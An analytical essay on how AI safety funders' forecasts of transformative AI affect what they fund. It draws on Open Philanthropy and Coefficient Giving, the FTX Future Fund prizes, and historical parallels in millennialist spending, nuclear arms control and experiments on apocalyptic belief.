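Spending inside AI companies may affect the interpretation of grant records more. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for outside researchers and says the company invests heavily in its own alignment research, without giving a figure. If companies already pay for most of the testing and monitoring, a charity might sensibly concentrate on ambitious theory, and a high one-shot share would then reflect division of labour rather than the expectation of a decisive transformation. Companies could equally neglect accident reporting because it embarrasses them, which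 would give even a charity that expected such a transformation good reason to fund it.

Funders can also support only work that somebody is able to do. Project Tailwind calls talent the main bottleneck, and Coefficient Giving says lack of staff time limits its own giving. Coefficient Giving's grant list may still reveal more about its beliefs than most funders' lists do, because it usually looks for projects itself instead of waiting for applications. Funds that take open applications depend more on who applies. EA Funds values open applications because they bring in projects that nobody at the fund would have thought to request.

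Concerns about reputation and legal risk also affect grants. Manifund reports that the company running the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process did not forward some applications that evaluators had recommended in 2026. The company also says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. Such a rule is more likely to exclude a protest movement than a laboratory, whatever the donors expect from the future.

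Dollars are a poor measure of how much a funder values different kinds of work, because some kinds cost less than others. Resolution needs well-paid mathematicians and a lot of computing power, while campaigners for a halt mostly need salaries, travel and room hire. PauseAI's $1.5 million might cover most of what it could usefully do in a year. If so, its small share of the total would be weak evidence of how much Tallinn values its work. Comparing a funder's grants over time avoids some of this problem, because the relative costs of research and campaigning change more slowly than people's forecasts have.

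## What funders did when their expectations changed

When a funder changed its mind, comparing its grants before and after can give clues about whether its beliefs shaped its funding. One year's grants can't show this. But other things usually changed at the same time, such as how much money the funder had or which projects needed support.

### Karnofsky's objections to the Singularity Institute

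Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of it. He expected AI to matter long before he funded any work on its dangers. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn admitted that nobody knew when the world would need AI safety tools, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

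Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out three main objections to the institute's plan for a friendly superintelligence:

- **Nobody could test the plan.** Suppose the institute had a formal argument that its AI was friendly, and 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked it. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when people can't try them out and correct them.
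- **AI could be a tool.** Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but doesn't drive anyone there. Karnofsky thought very advanced AI could work the same way, which would be much safer than an AI that acted on its own conclusions.
- **The theory assumed a sudden jump.** He thought such a jump unlikely. Specialised AI might come first, for example, and change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet existed.

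Karnofsky also doubted the institute's competence. In 2009, for example, it lost nearly $119,000 to theft when its annual budget was about $541,000. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to save their money for other organisations. In 2012, then, he accepted that the transformation might be vast, doubted that it would be abrupt, and opposed funding the best-known one-shot intervention.

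### What changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his later change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). Most importantly, he came to interpret experts' silence differently. He had assumed that if AI were so dangerous, the relevant experts would say so, and that they probably had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no particular reason to dismiss it.

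Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

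Progress in AI mattered too. Reinforcement learning seemed to make it easier to build an AI that acts than one that only advises. But Karnofsky already considered alignment a real risk by early 2015, and he significantly changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive over the rest of that year. His new forecast therefore can't have started the process.

He had also become less insistent on feedback. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he found more successes than he expected among people who had planned far ahead with little chance to test their ideas. This made him more willing to fund speculative work of any kind. His social circle had changed too, and he shared a house with a colleague who had close ties to effective altruism, but he thought this had only a minor influence.

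In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent. He wrote that without this belief, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority. His forecast relied heavily on long discussions with three close friends, all young researchers, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

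### What Open Philanthropy then funded

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called the cause a larger bet than any other that year, but he meant mainly a bet of senior staff's time. Few projects were ready for funding. His *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports about $11 million in AI grants for 2016, less than the foundation gave to biosecurity ($21 million), criminal justice reform ($20 million) or farm animal welfare ($15 million).

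The foundation's total giving grew from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016. The $1.2 million it put into the Future of Life Institute's programme in 2015 was at least 6 per cent of that year's total, and the $11 million in AI grants in 2016 was at most 11 per cent. Most of the rise in AI grants therefore reflects the growth in its overall giving.

Most of the $11 million went to academic centres and existing organisations. Besides the Berkeley centre, the main recipients were the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms ($2.4 million) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (about $2 million). Karnofsky wanted to support work that would be useful in many different futures, and above all to get more technically skilled people thinking about the risks.

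He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality, partly because they would probably develop gradually and leave people time to respond. But for the dangers that might leave less time, he funded a range of research and training instead of looking for one decisive solution.

Before deciding whether to fund MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, Open Philanthropy arranged an extensive review of five of MIRI's best recent results. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the reviewers agreed that this theoretical research was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Expecting transformative AI sooner therefore counted against the research. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it had recognised the alignment problem early. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*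 (2017) then announced $3.75 million over three years, so a poor fit with the forecast didn't rule out funding.

Grants could also grow without a change in the forecast. Around 2021, Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was more than 10 per cent, almost exactly what he had said in 2016. Yet in 2017 alone, the foundation promised nearly $34 million to OpenAI and MIRI, about three times its total AI grants for the year before.

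### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The FTX Future Fund was a foundation that gave away part of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. In September 2022 it published three of the probabilities behind its AI grants and offered outsiders $500,000 for any argument that persuaded it to move one of them to a set threshold.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
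| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the fund's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or of AGI by 2043, below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. The fund said its interest in AI depended on difficult judgements of this kind, and that better ones could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. Few funders have said so plainly in advance that a change in their beliefs would change their grants. None of the three claims was about how abruptly AI would improve, so the prize wouldn't have shown directly whether beliefs about abruptness affected funding.

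FTX collapsed in November, before the competition closed, and the fund's staff resigned without awarding the prizes. The fund stopped making grants because it had lost its money, not because anyone had persuaded it to change its probability estimates.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. It asked how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely a catastrophic loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It set no thresholds. Six essays won a total of $225,000, with two receiving $50,000 each, two $37,500 each and two $25,000 each.

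One of the two top essays argued that low real interest rates suggest investors don't expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone soon. If they expected either, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher returns. The other top essay argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap beyond its alignment. All six winners gave reasons to expect AGI later or to worry less about losing control of it.

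An essay could win the contest without changing anyone's probability, and the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning entries. Open Philanthropy kept funding AI work afterwards and more than doubled its main AI commitments between 2024 and 2025. The contest is therefore little evidence of what the foundation would have done if one of these essays had persuaded it.

### Coefficient Giving since 2024

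Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest recent case. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, came from its global health work and was initially sceptical of its focus on AI. In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. He added that colleagues with shorter timelines had predicted events much better, and that he was coming to see rapid progress as the norm.

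In September the foundation's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking also reported shorter timelines, citing rapid progress, AI that writes software, unprecedented growth in AI companies' revenue, and personal experience using AI. The table gives the foundation's commitments in millions of dollars. The AI row covers technical safety, security and field-building.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
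| AI safety | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| All causes | about 670 | over 1,000 | about 2,000 expected |
| AI safety's share | about 25% | about 35% | about 50% |

The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's September announcement. The estimate for all causes in 2026 comes from Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). The 2024 total is inferred from Berger's report that giving rose by more than half in 2025.

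If AI had kept its 2024 share of the total, it would have received about $500 million in 2026. Growth in the total therefore accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the rise since 2024, and AI's larger share accounts for the rest. The split is approximate because shorter timelines may also have helped increase the total.

Coefficient said it was acting faster because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and because many new donors may soon enter the field. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years, and those that grow now will be able to use later donations well. The prospect of new donors would be a reason to act faster even if transformative AI were a long way off.

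The foundation also changed how it makes grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member investigating it. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. It encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for staff. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

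### Whether the work changed or only its scale

Coefficient says that most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI is far off. If so, shorter timelines mainly affected how much it gave and how quickly. This fits Cook and Corlouer's model, in which a nearer deadline changed the rate of spending much more than the balance between research and influence.

The mix did change in one respect. According to Berger, grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, or from about 27 to 45 per cent of the total if they all fall within the AI figures above. Berger attributes the rise to better AI models, which had made it easier to study safety by experiment. A few years earlier the field had lacked promising lines of research, but by early 2025 it was mainly short of money and people. The foundation responded with a call for proposals and spread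 the $157 million over more than 200 grants. AI progress can therefore change what a funder supports by giving researchers something to study, even if the funder's forecast stays the same.

How quickly a funder spends may also affect which work it supports. A foundation that wants to commit a billion dollars in a year, with limited staff, will favour organisations that can each spend tens of millions. A laboratory that buys computing power can do this more easily than a group of three people who advise regulators, so laboratory research could receive a larger share of funding even if nobody at the foundation preferred it.

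Coefficient also has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams are organised by subject and hedge across timelines. Comparing Zabel's grants with theirs would be an unusually good test of how expected timelines affect funding, because the teams share donors and many potential grantees. But the foundation hasn't published a separate list of her team's grants, and in March Berger wrote that Zabel was still building the team and sorting through possible projects.

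### Other explanations for the growth

The effect of donors' wealth on their giving is hard to separate from the effect of their beliefs. Coefficient's main backers are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Berger wrote in March that their foundation, Good Ventures, was eager to give faster. Smith reports an estimate that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give almost $40 billion a year. Rapid AI progress makes these companies more valuable and leads people to expect transformative AI soon, so wealth and that expectation would tend to grow together even if neither caused the other.

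A fall in a funder's wealth can also hide the effect of its beliefs on its grants. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by half and then recovered, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's 2023 progress report. Anyone comparing its grants from those years with its forecasts would have to allow for this.

Staff time limits spending too. In March, Berger already took short timelines seriously but warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers had to choose between expanding existing organisations and the slower work of creating new ones. Two of the foundation's staff then led a project to speed up grantmaking, and six months after Berger's warning the foundation expected to nearly triple its AI giving. Shorter timelines may have motivated the project, but the foundation would have given less under its old procedures, even with the same beliefs.

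The Hugging Face break-in in July may have added urgency. Redwood Research helped to investigate it, which gave the foundation evidence that earlier support for Redwood had been worthwhile. But the announcement doesn't list the incident among its reasons. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November, and the growth had begun well before July.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a rough comparison. It nearly doubled its recommendations in 2026, but Manifund reports that Tallinn is paying only $34 million of the main round, about as much as the fund recommended in 2025. Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder, is paying the other $29 million. Tallinn has also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons and at least $5 million for the inspection prize, so his giving has probably grown, but much more slowly than Coefficient's. He was worried about AI long before 2024 and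 may have had less reason to change his mind. If beliefs affect the size of grants, one would expect his giving to change less too, though he may simply have less money to add.

The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, just as many people in the field were shortening their timelines. EA Funds closed it in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, which made it harder for them to act on their views about AI.

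## What earlier expectations of the end did to spending

AI safety funders have been revising their forecasts for little more than a decade, and nobody knows yet whether the latest ones are right. Older expectations of the end have had more time to prove false or to change what people paid for. Two groups to compare with AI safety funders are American Protestants in the nineteenth century and the campaigners who have tried to prevent nuclear war since 1945.

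### Two beliefs about the millennium

Many nineteenth-century American Protestants expected the thousand years of godly rule foretold in the Book of Revelation, but they disagreed about when Christ would return. Postmillennialists thought he would come after the thousand years, once people had gradually made the world better, while premillennialists thought he would come before them, to a world that was getting worse. Both groups expected a vast change, but premillennialists also expected it to be abrupt, and many thought it was near.

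In 1859 a theological journal called postmillennialism the "commonly received doctrine" among American Protestants, according to *The Erosion of Postmillennialism in American Religious Thought, 1865–1925* (Moorhead, 1984). *Critical Junctures in American Evangelicalism* (Balmer, 2006) credits this belief with much of the period's social reform. Evangelicals who thought they had to build God's kingdom themselves campaigned against slavery and drink, supported public schools and opened seminaries for women. The minister Lyman Beecher set out to abolish duelling after Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in 1804, because he thought duels had no place in such a kingdom.

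After the Civil War many evangelicals took up the premillennialism of John Nelson Darby, a former Anglican priest who visited North America seven times between 1859 and 1874. Darby taught that Jesus might return at any moment and that society's decay was a sign of his return. The revivalist Dwight Moody called the world a wrecked vessel and said God had given him a lifeboat. According to Balmer, these believers saw little reason to improve a doomed world and thought money and staff should go to evangelism and missions.

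Evangelicals even saved on their church buildings. Balmer explains that cinder blocks and folding chairs would do if Jesus was coming soon. He adds that they were also short of money, because those who left the older denominations after the disputes of the 1920s had to give up their churches and endowments.

Moody's own life seems to show a belief changing how somebody used their time, but the evidence is mixed. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed his church, his home and the local YMCA. According to a biographical article in Christianity Today, he then decided that he had spent too much energy on committees and fund-raising, and that Christ's return would change the world when social work could not. But the fire had also just destroyed the institutions that needed the committees, which may explain some of the change. Christianity Today's *How Moody Changed Revivalism* (1990) argues that he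 never turned away from reform and in fact strengthened its existing link with revivalism.

### Other reasons for the decline of reform

Balmer's account suggests that events changed people's beliefs about the end, at least at first. Northern evangelicals had expected God to give them a quick victory in the Civil War, and didn't get one. Then the cities filled with poor immigrants, many of them Catholic or Jewish, who didn't share evangelical views about drink. The world no longer seemed to be improving, so evangelicals looked for a reading of the Bible that fitted its decline. If Balmer is right, disappointment with reform might have reduced spending on it even if Darby had stayed in Britain.

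The timing is also awkward, because Darby's ideas were spreading by the 1870s, but many revivalists, including some premillennialists, were still working among the urban poor in the 1890s. George Marsden, the best-known historian of the movement, placed the sharp decline in such work in the early twentieth century in his 1980 book *Fundamentalism and American Culture*. He thought the crucial cause was a reaction against the Social Gospel, as conservatives came to distrust reform once liberal ministers had taken it up.

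In *Fundamentalism and American Culture, Almost a Half Century Later*, Marsden (2025) recalls that some premillennialists compared political reform to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Other fundamentalists of the 1920s ran campaigns for political purity in their towns. He warns against reducing a movement to one of its parts and against expecting people to act consistently on their stated beliefs.

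The later history supports him. In Christianity Today's *The Sword of the Lord*, Marsden describes how fundamentalists mostly stayed out of national politics until the 1970s, then became a leading part of a solid bloc in the Republican Party. One of their leaders, Tim LaHaye, later co-wrote the *Left Behind* novels, in which Jesus removes believers from the earth. People like LaHaye still expected Christ to return soon, so the expectation alone can't explain why their predecessors stayed out of politics.

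The two camps were also less distinct than their names suggest. According to Fletcher (2005), Moorhead argues in another article that postmillennialists shared much of the premillennialists' belief in coming cataclysms.

I would carry only part of this over to AI.

Premillennialists believed that nobody could prevent the end, so they had no one-shot intervention to fund. Evangelism, unlike a one-shot intervention, could partly succeed, since a missionary who converted half a village believed those people were saved. Premillennialists neglected work that would bring slow benefits to a world they expected to end. A funder who expects transformative AI within three years might likewise refuse to fund a ten-year civil service reform, without becoming any more interested in pivotal acts.

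### What the Adventists built

William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated that Jesus would return in 1843 or 1844. Balmer estimates that about fifty thousand people believed him. As the final date of October 22, 1844 approached, some of them left their crops in the fields, which would have been a reasonable choice if Jesus had returned that day.

Most of Miller's followers drifted away after the date passed. One group concluded that Christ had instead begun a new stage of his work in heaven that day and would return to earth soon, at a time nobody could calculate. This group organised the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863, opened a health institute in Battle Creek, Michigan, in 1866, and founded a college there in 1874. The church now runs more than 200 hospitals and thousands of schools, and it still teaches that Christ will return soon.

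Adventists are premillennialists who built institutions even though they expected an imminent end, partly because of their beliefs. Ellen White, whom they regarded as a prophet, taught that caring for the body was part of preparing for Christ's return, and medical work also gave missionaries a way to meet people. Giving up the fixed date presumably helped too, since people who expect the end soon, but not in a particular year, can start a hospital and reasonably hope to finish it.

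AI forecasts fall between these two positions. A funder who is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 is much like Miller's followers in the summer of 1844, while one who spreads the probability over twenty years has time to build. But the Adventists are also unusually well documented, because groups that built nothing after 1844 left historians much less to study.

### One world or none

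In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a group of atomic scientists published *One World or None*, a short book whose title referred to the choice between international control and destruction. Its contributors included Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer. One chapter described what an atomic bomb would do to Manhattan, and another argued that there was no defence against it.

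That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a United Nations commission, telling its members they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the mines, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

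The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and would not surrender its veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody could put it into effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan was a one-shot intervention. An authority that controlled the uranium in only half the world would not have prevented an arms race with the other half. But the plan's failure is weak evidence against such plans, because Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any version.

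The measures governments did agree on were much smaller. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without authority. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China didn't sign and went on testing in the air, but the treaty still greatly reduced fallout. Later agreements limited and then reduced the number of missiles.

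Some people worked on both kinds of solution. The physicist Leo Szilard wrote a chapter on inspection for *One World or None*. Although he believed that humanity faced a final choice, he also proposed modest measures, and in 1960 he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to accept a hotline.

The world had over 56,000 nuclear weapons when the Ploughshares foundation began in 1981 and now has a little over 12,000, according to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, gives foundations much of the credit for the progress since the 1960s. For example, scholars at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution worked out how to secure Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union was collapsing, when there was no other plan. Krepon's own career depended on foundation grants, so he was not a neutral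 judge.

Gradual gains can also disappear. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, and Legis1 reports that nothing has replaced it.

### Whether luck explains survival

One objection is that the world was lucky, because some close calls depended on the judgment of individual officers rather than on a hotline or a test ban. During the Cuban missile crisis, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

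Survival is weak evidence either way. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be about 45 per cent. If the risk were a tenth as high, the chance would be about 92 per cent, so eighty years without nuclear war favour the lower figure by only about two to one. We also can't tell from survival what kept the risk low, which might have been arms control or simply leaders' fear of dying.

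The measures are easier to judge one at a time. A coded lock makes an unauthorised launch harder even if no one ever attempts one, and a treaty that removes missiles leaves fewer to launch by mistake. Krepon complains that people measure success by what happens, when success in this field often means that nothing did. He is right, but funders still need some way to tell a useful programme from a useless one.

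The nuclear case applies to AI best in relations between governments, which need ways to talk, inspect and avoid accidents when they distrust each other, whichever technology they fear. It applies poorly to controlling the technology itself, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might look for ways around its safeguards. Enriched uranium is also much harder to make and hide than a copy of a computer file. And people had seventeen years between Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, then survived the crisis and could learn from it. An abrupt AI takeoff might not leave them that much time or a chance to learn afterward.

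### MacArthur's nuclear Big Bet

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, formally began its nuclear work in 1984 by trying to bring new people and ideas into a neglected field. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, it made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million.

From 2015, the MacArthur Foundation put much of its money into a few time-limited "Big Bets". *Nuclear Challenges*, its announcement of the nuclear bet, said these bets "strive toward transformative change" and called the materials used in nuclear weapons an existential threat. The goal was for every country to stop making highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate its stocks. MacArthur hoped for a stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a worldwide agreement on the materials by 2030.

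The foundation hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the programme. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) looked at 228 grants worth $100.8 million. They distinguished palliative gains, which soften a decline, from stabilising gains, which prevent further decline, and transformative gains, which bring improvement.

The evaluators found many smaller gains. Grantees had kept diplomatic channels open while treaties collapsed, which the evaluators classed as palliative. Grantees had also contributed to decisions such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and American funding for research into submarines that run on less dangerous fuel. But the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the programme began, talks on a worldwide ban on producing nuclear weapons materials had stalled, and the evaluators saw no clear "line of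 sight" to the goals for 2025 or 2030. They couldn't tell how much to blame the political climate and how much to blame the plan.

MacArthur gave the same reason for ending its nuclear grants. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explain that they could not see how the programme would reach its ambitious goals in the time allowed. The foundation announced in 2021 that it would stop making the grants in 2023, after a final round of about $30 million.

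Grantees were baffled. The Arms Control Association got $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget from MacArthur. In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, it asked why the board hadn't changed its goals and funded nuclear work with clearer results. Krepon thought MacArthur had set itself a test nobody could pass. He wrote that big problems "resist eradication" and need steady management.

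The demand for transformative results seems to have helped push MacArthur out of work that was making smaller gains. It was probably not the only cause, since the foundation had a new president and its lead nuclear programme officer had left for another foundation. On its page about the evaluation, MacArthur says that the report was one of several inputs to the decision, and that it was never a judgement on the wider nuclear field. The Big Bets were also designed to be temporary, and MacArthur lists end dates between 2023 and 2026 for all four of the first round, including those on criminal justice and climate. Still, MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) confirms that the nuclear programme ended earlier than planned.

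MacArthur's exit damaged the field. The foundation had been the largest remaining funder, and by 2024 only about half of the core organisations it supported in the final round had found any replacement money.

MacArthur's case is more about how a funder judges success than about what it expects to happen. MacArthur didn't think that one event would soon decide the course of history, and it didn't move its nuclear money to a bolder disarmament plan. But an AI safety funder could repeat the mistake by asking every grantee to show a path to solving alignment by 2030. A group that tests models for dangerous abilities might fail that requirement even in a year when its tests prevented a serious accident.

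### Cases chosen with hindsight

Anyone who picks historical examples already knows how they turned out, and other examples would support other conclusions. The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first led to the Manhattan Project, an enormous gamble on a single result, which succeeded in about three years. The year 2000 computer bug had a fixed deadline, and some people expected civilisation to collapse. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing programs one at a time. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether that was because the repairs worked or because the danger had been exaggerated.

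The beliefs also rested on very different evidence. Miller got his date by reading 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years. *One World or None* drew on what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI forecasters have measurements of rapid progress and a few alarming incidents, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Leaving the crops in the field was a mistake because the prophecy was false, so it can't show that a funder should ignore a well-founded deadline.

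The people in these histories differed in more than how they saw the end. Premillennialists and Social Gospel ministers also disagreed about the Bible, politics and immigration, and MacArthur got a new president at about the time it changed its view.

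## What experiments and surveys show

In historical cases, some other difference between believers and their neighbours may always explain how each group spent its money. Experimenters can sometimes randomly assign what people read or hear, and surveys can measure some of the other differences. Hardly any of this research concerns AI funders. Most of it tests whether people act on an expectation that the world will end, or whether that expectation makes them more willing to pay for protection. For the hypothesis about AI to be true, the expectation would also have to change which kind of protection people choose.

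### Money when the end is near

Harold Camping, a Californian radio host, predicted that Jesus would take the saved up to heaven on May 21, 2011. His network spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the prediction. In the two weeks before the date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues tested whether his followers sincerely believed it (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

The researchers offered each person a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum in four weeks, when the date would have passed. Participants saw fifty amounts between $1 and $500 and circled each one they would rather wait for. Coin tosses then decided whether the choice counted. If it did, a researcher drew one of the fifty amounts from a bag. Anyone who had circled that amount got a cheque for it, payable in four weeks, and everyone else got $5. Participants couldn't gain by misstating their preferences, because circling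 an amount didn't make it larger.

Of the 23 followers in the final sample, 22 preferred $5 now to $500 in four weeks, and the other would wait for no less than $200. A comparison group of 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who set no date for the end of the world, typically agreed to wait for $7. If Camping's followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, $500 in four weeks should have been worth about $357 to them now. Choosing $5 instead implies that those 22 followers gave the world at most a 1.4 per cent chance of continuing.

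Some people sincerely expect the world to end and will give up money because of it. Polls are a poorer guide to how sincere such beliefs are. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which one person in seven said the end was near and 8 per cent expected it that December, but few of them seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them.

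The Adventists gave Judgement Day an average chance of about 40 per cent within their lifetimes, yet they were about as patient as people in other studies. The experiment couldn't show whether only a fixed date changes how people handle money. A 40 per cent chance spread evenly over thirty years is about one in a thousand for any four weeks, which should have raised the amount an Adventist would require to wait four weeks by only half a cent. Testing payments delayed by ten or twenty years would reveal more about people who, like many AI funders, spread their forecast over decades.

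The sample was also tiny, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Augenblick and colleagues randomly set the chance that a choice would count at either 6 or 50 per cent, to see whether the belief would weaken when it was more likely to cost people money. The higher chance made no clear difference. The researchers couldn't randomly assign the belief itself. Camping's followers also thought nobody could stop the end, so their choices don't show what they would have paid to prevent it.

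Nuclear war is a closer comparison in that respect, because people can try to prevent it. The economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that someone who expects a catastrophic war has less reason to save. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) tested this on American saving since the Second World War. His measures of the threat included the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to disaster. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared nineteen rich countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10 per cent increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

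That estimate is suspiciously large. Taken literally, it means that a country where 30 per cent more of the population feared war would save about 12 points less. The nineteen countries also differ in their pensions, taxes and age structure, and the sample is too small to adjust reliably for all of these. The evidence on individuals is more convincing. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Something they didn't measure might still make a person both fearful and short of money.

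All these studies concern how soon people expect an event, and they suggest that people who think time is short save less. A foundation that spends its endowment faster because it expects transformative AI soon is doing something similar, but it spends the money on trying to change the outcome, while a household that saves less because it fears a war presumably spends the difference on itself.

### Whether believers want protection

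The political scientists Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, found that Americans who believed in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies to curb global warming. According to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, belief in the Second Coming lowered the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act by more than 12 per cent. Barker and Bearce attribute the difference to believers' shorter time horizon, which makes benefits in the distant future matter less to them.

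The religious writer Joe Carter (2013) called the conclusion absurd. He described the belief in question as the belief that Jesus will return to Earth "someday", which a person can hold without expecting it this century. The belief is also too common to pick out people who think the end is near. *Belief in biblical end times stifling US climate change action* (Dolan, 2013) quotes Barker and Bearce's figure that 76 per cent of Republicans in their 2006 sample held it. In such a sample, belief in the Second Coming is tied to party, church and distrust of government, so the 12 per cent is weak evidence about time horizons.

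*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups, after six pilot studies with 2,079 people. The survey asked separately how near people thought the end was, whether humans would cause it, whether God would, how much personal influence they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

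Each participant then answered questions about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), extreme action included devoting 10 per cent of US economic output to the problem, declaring martial law and overthrowing the government.

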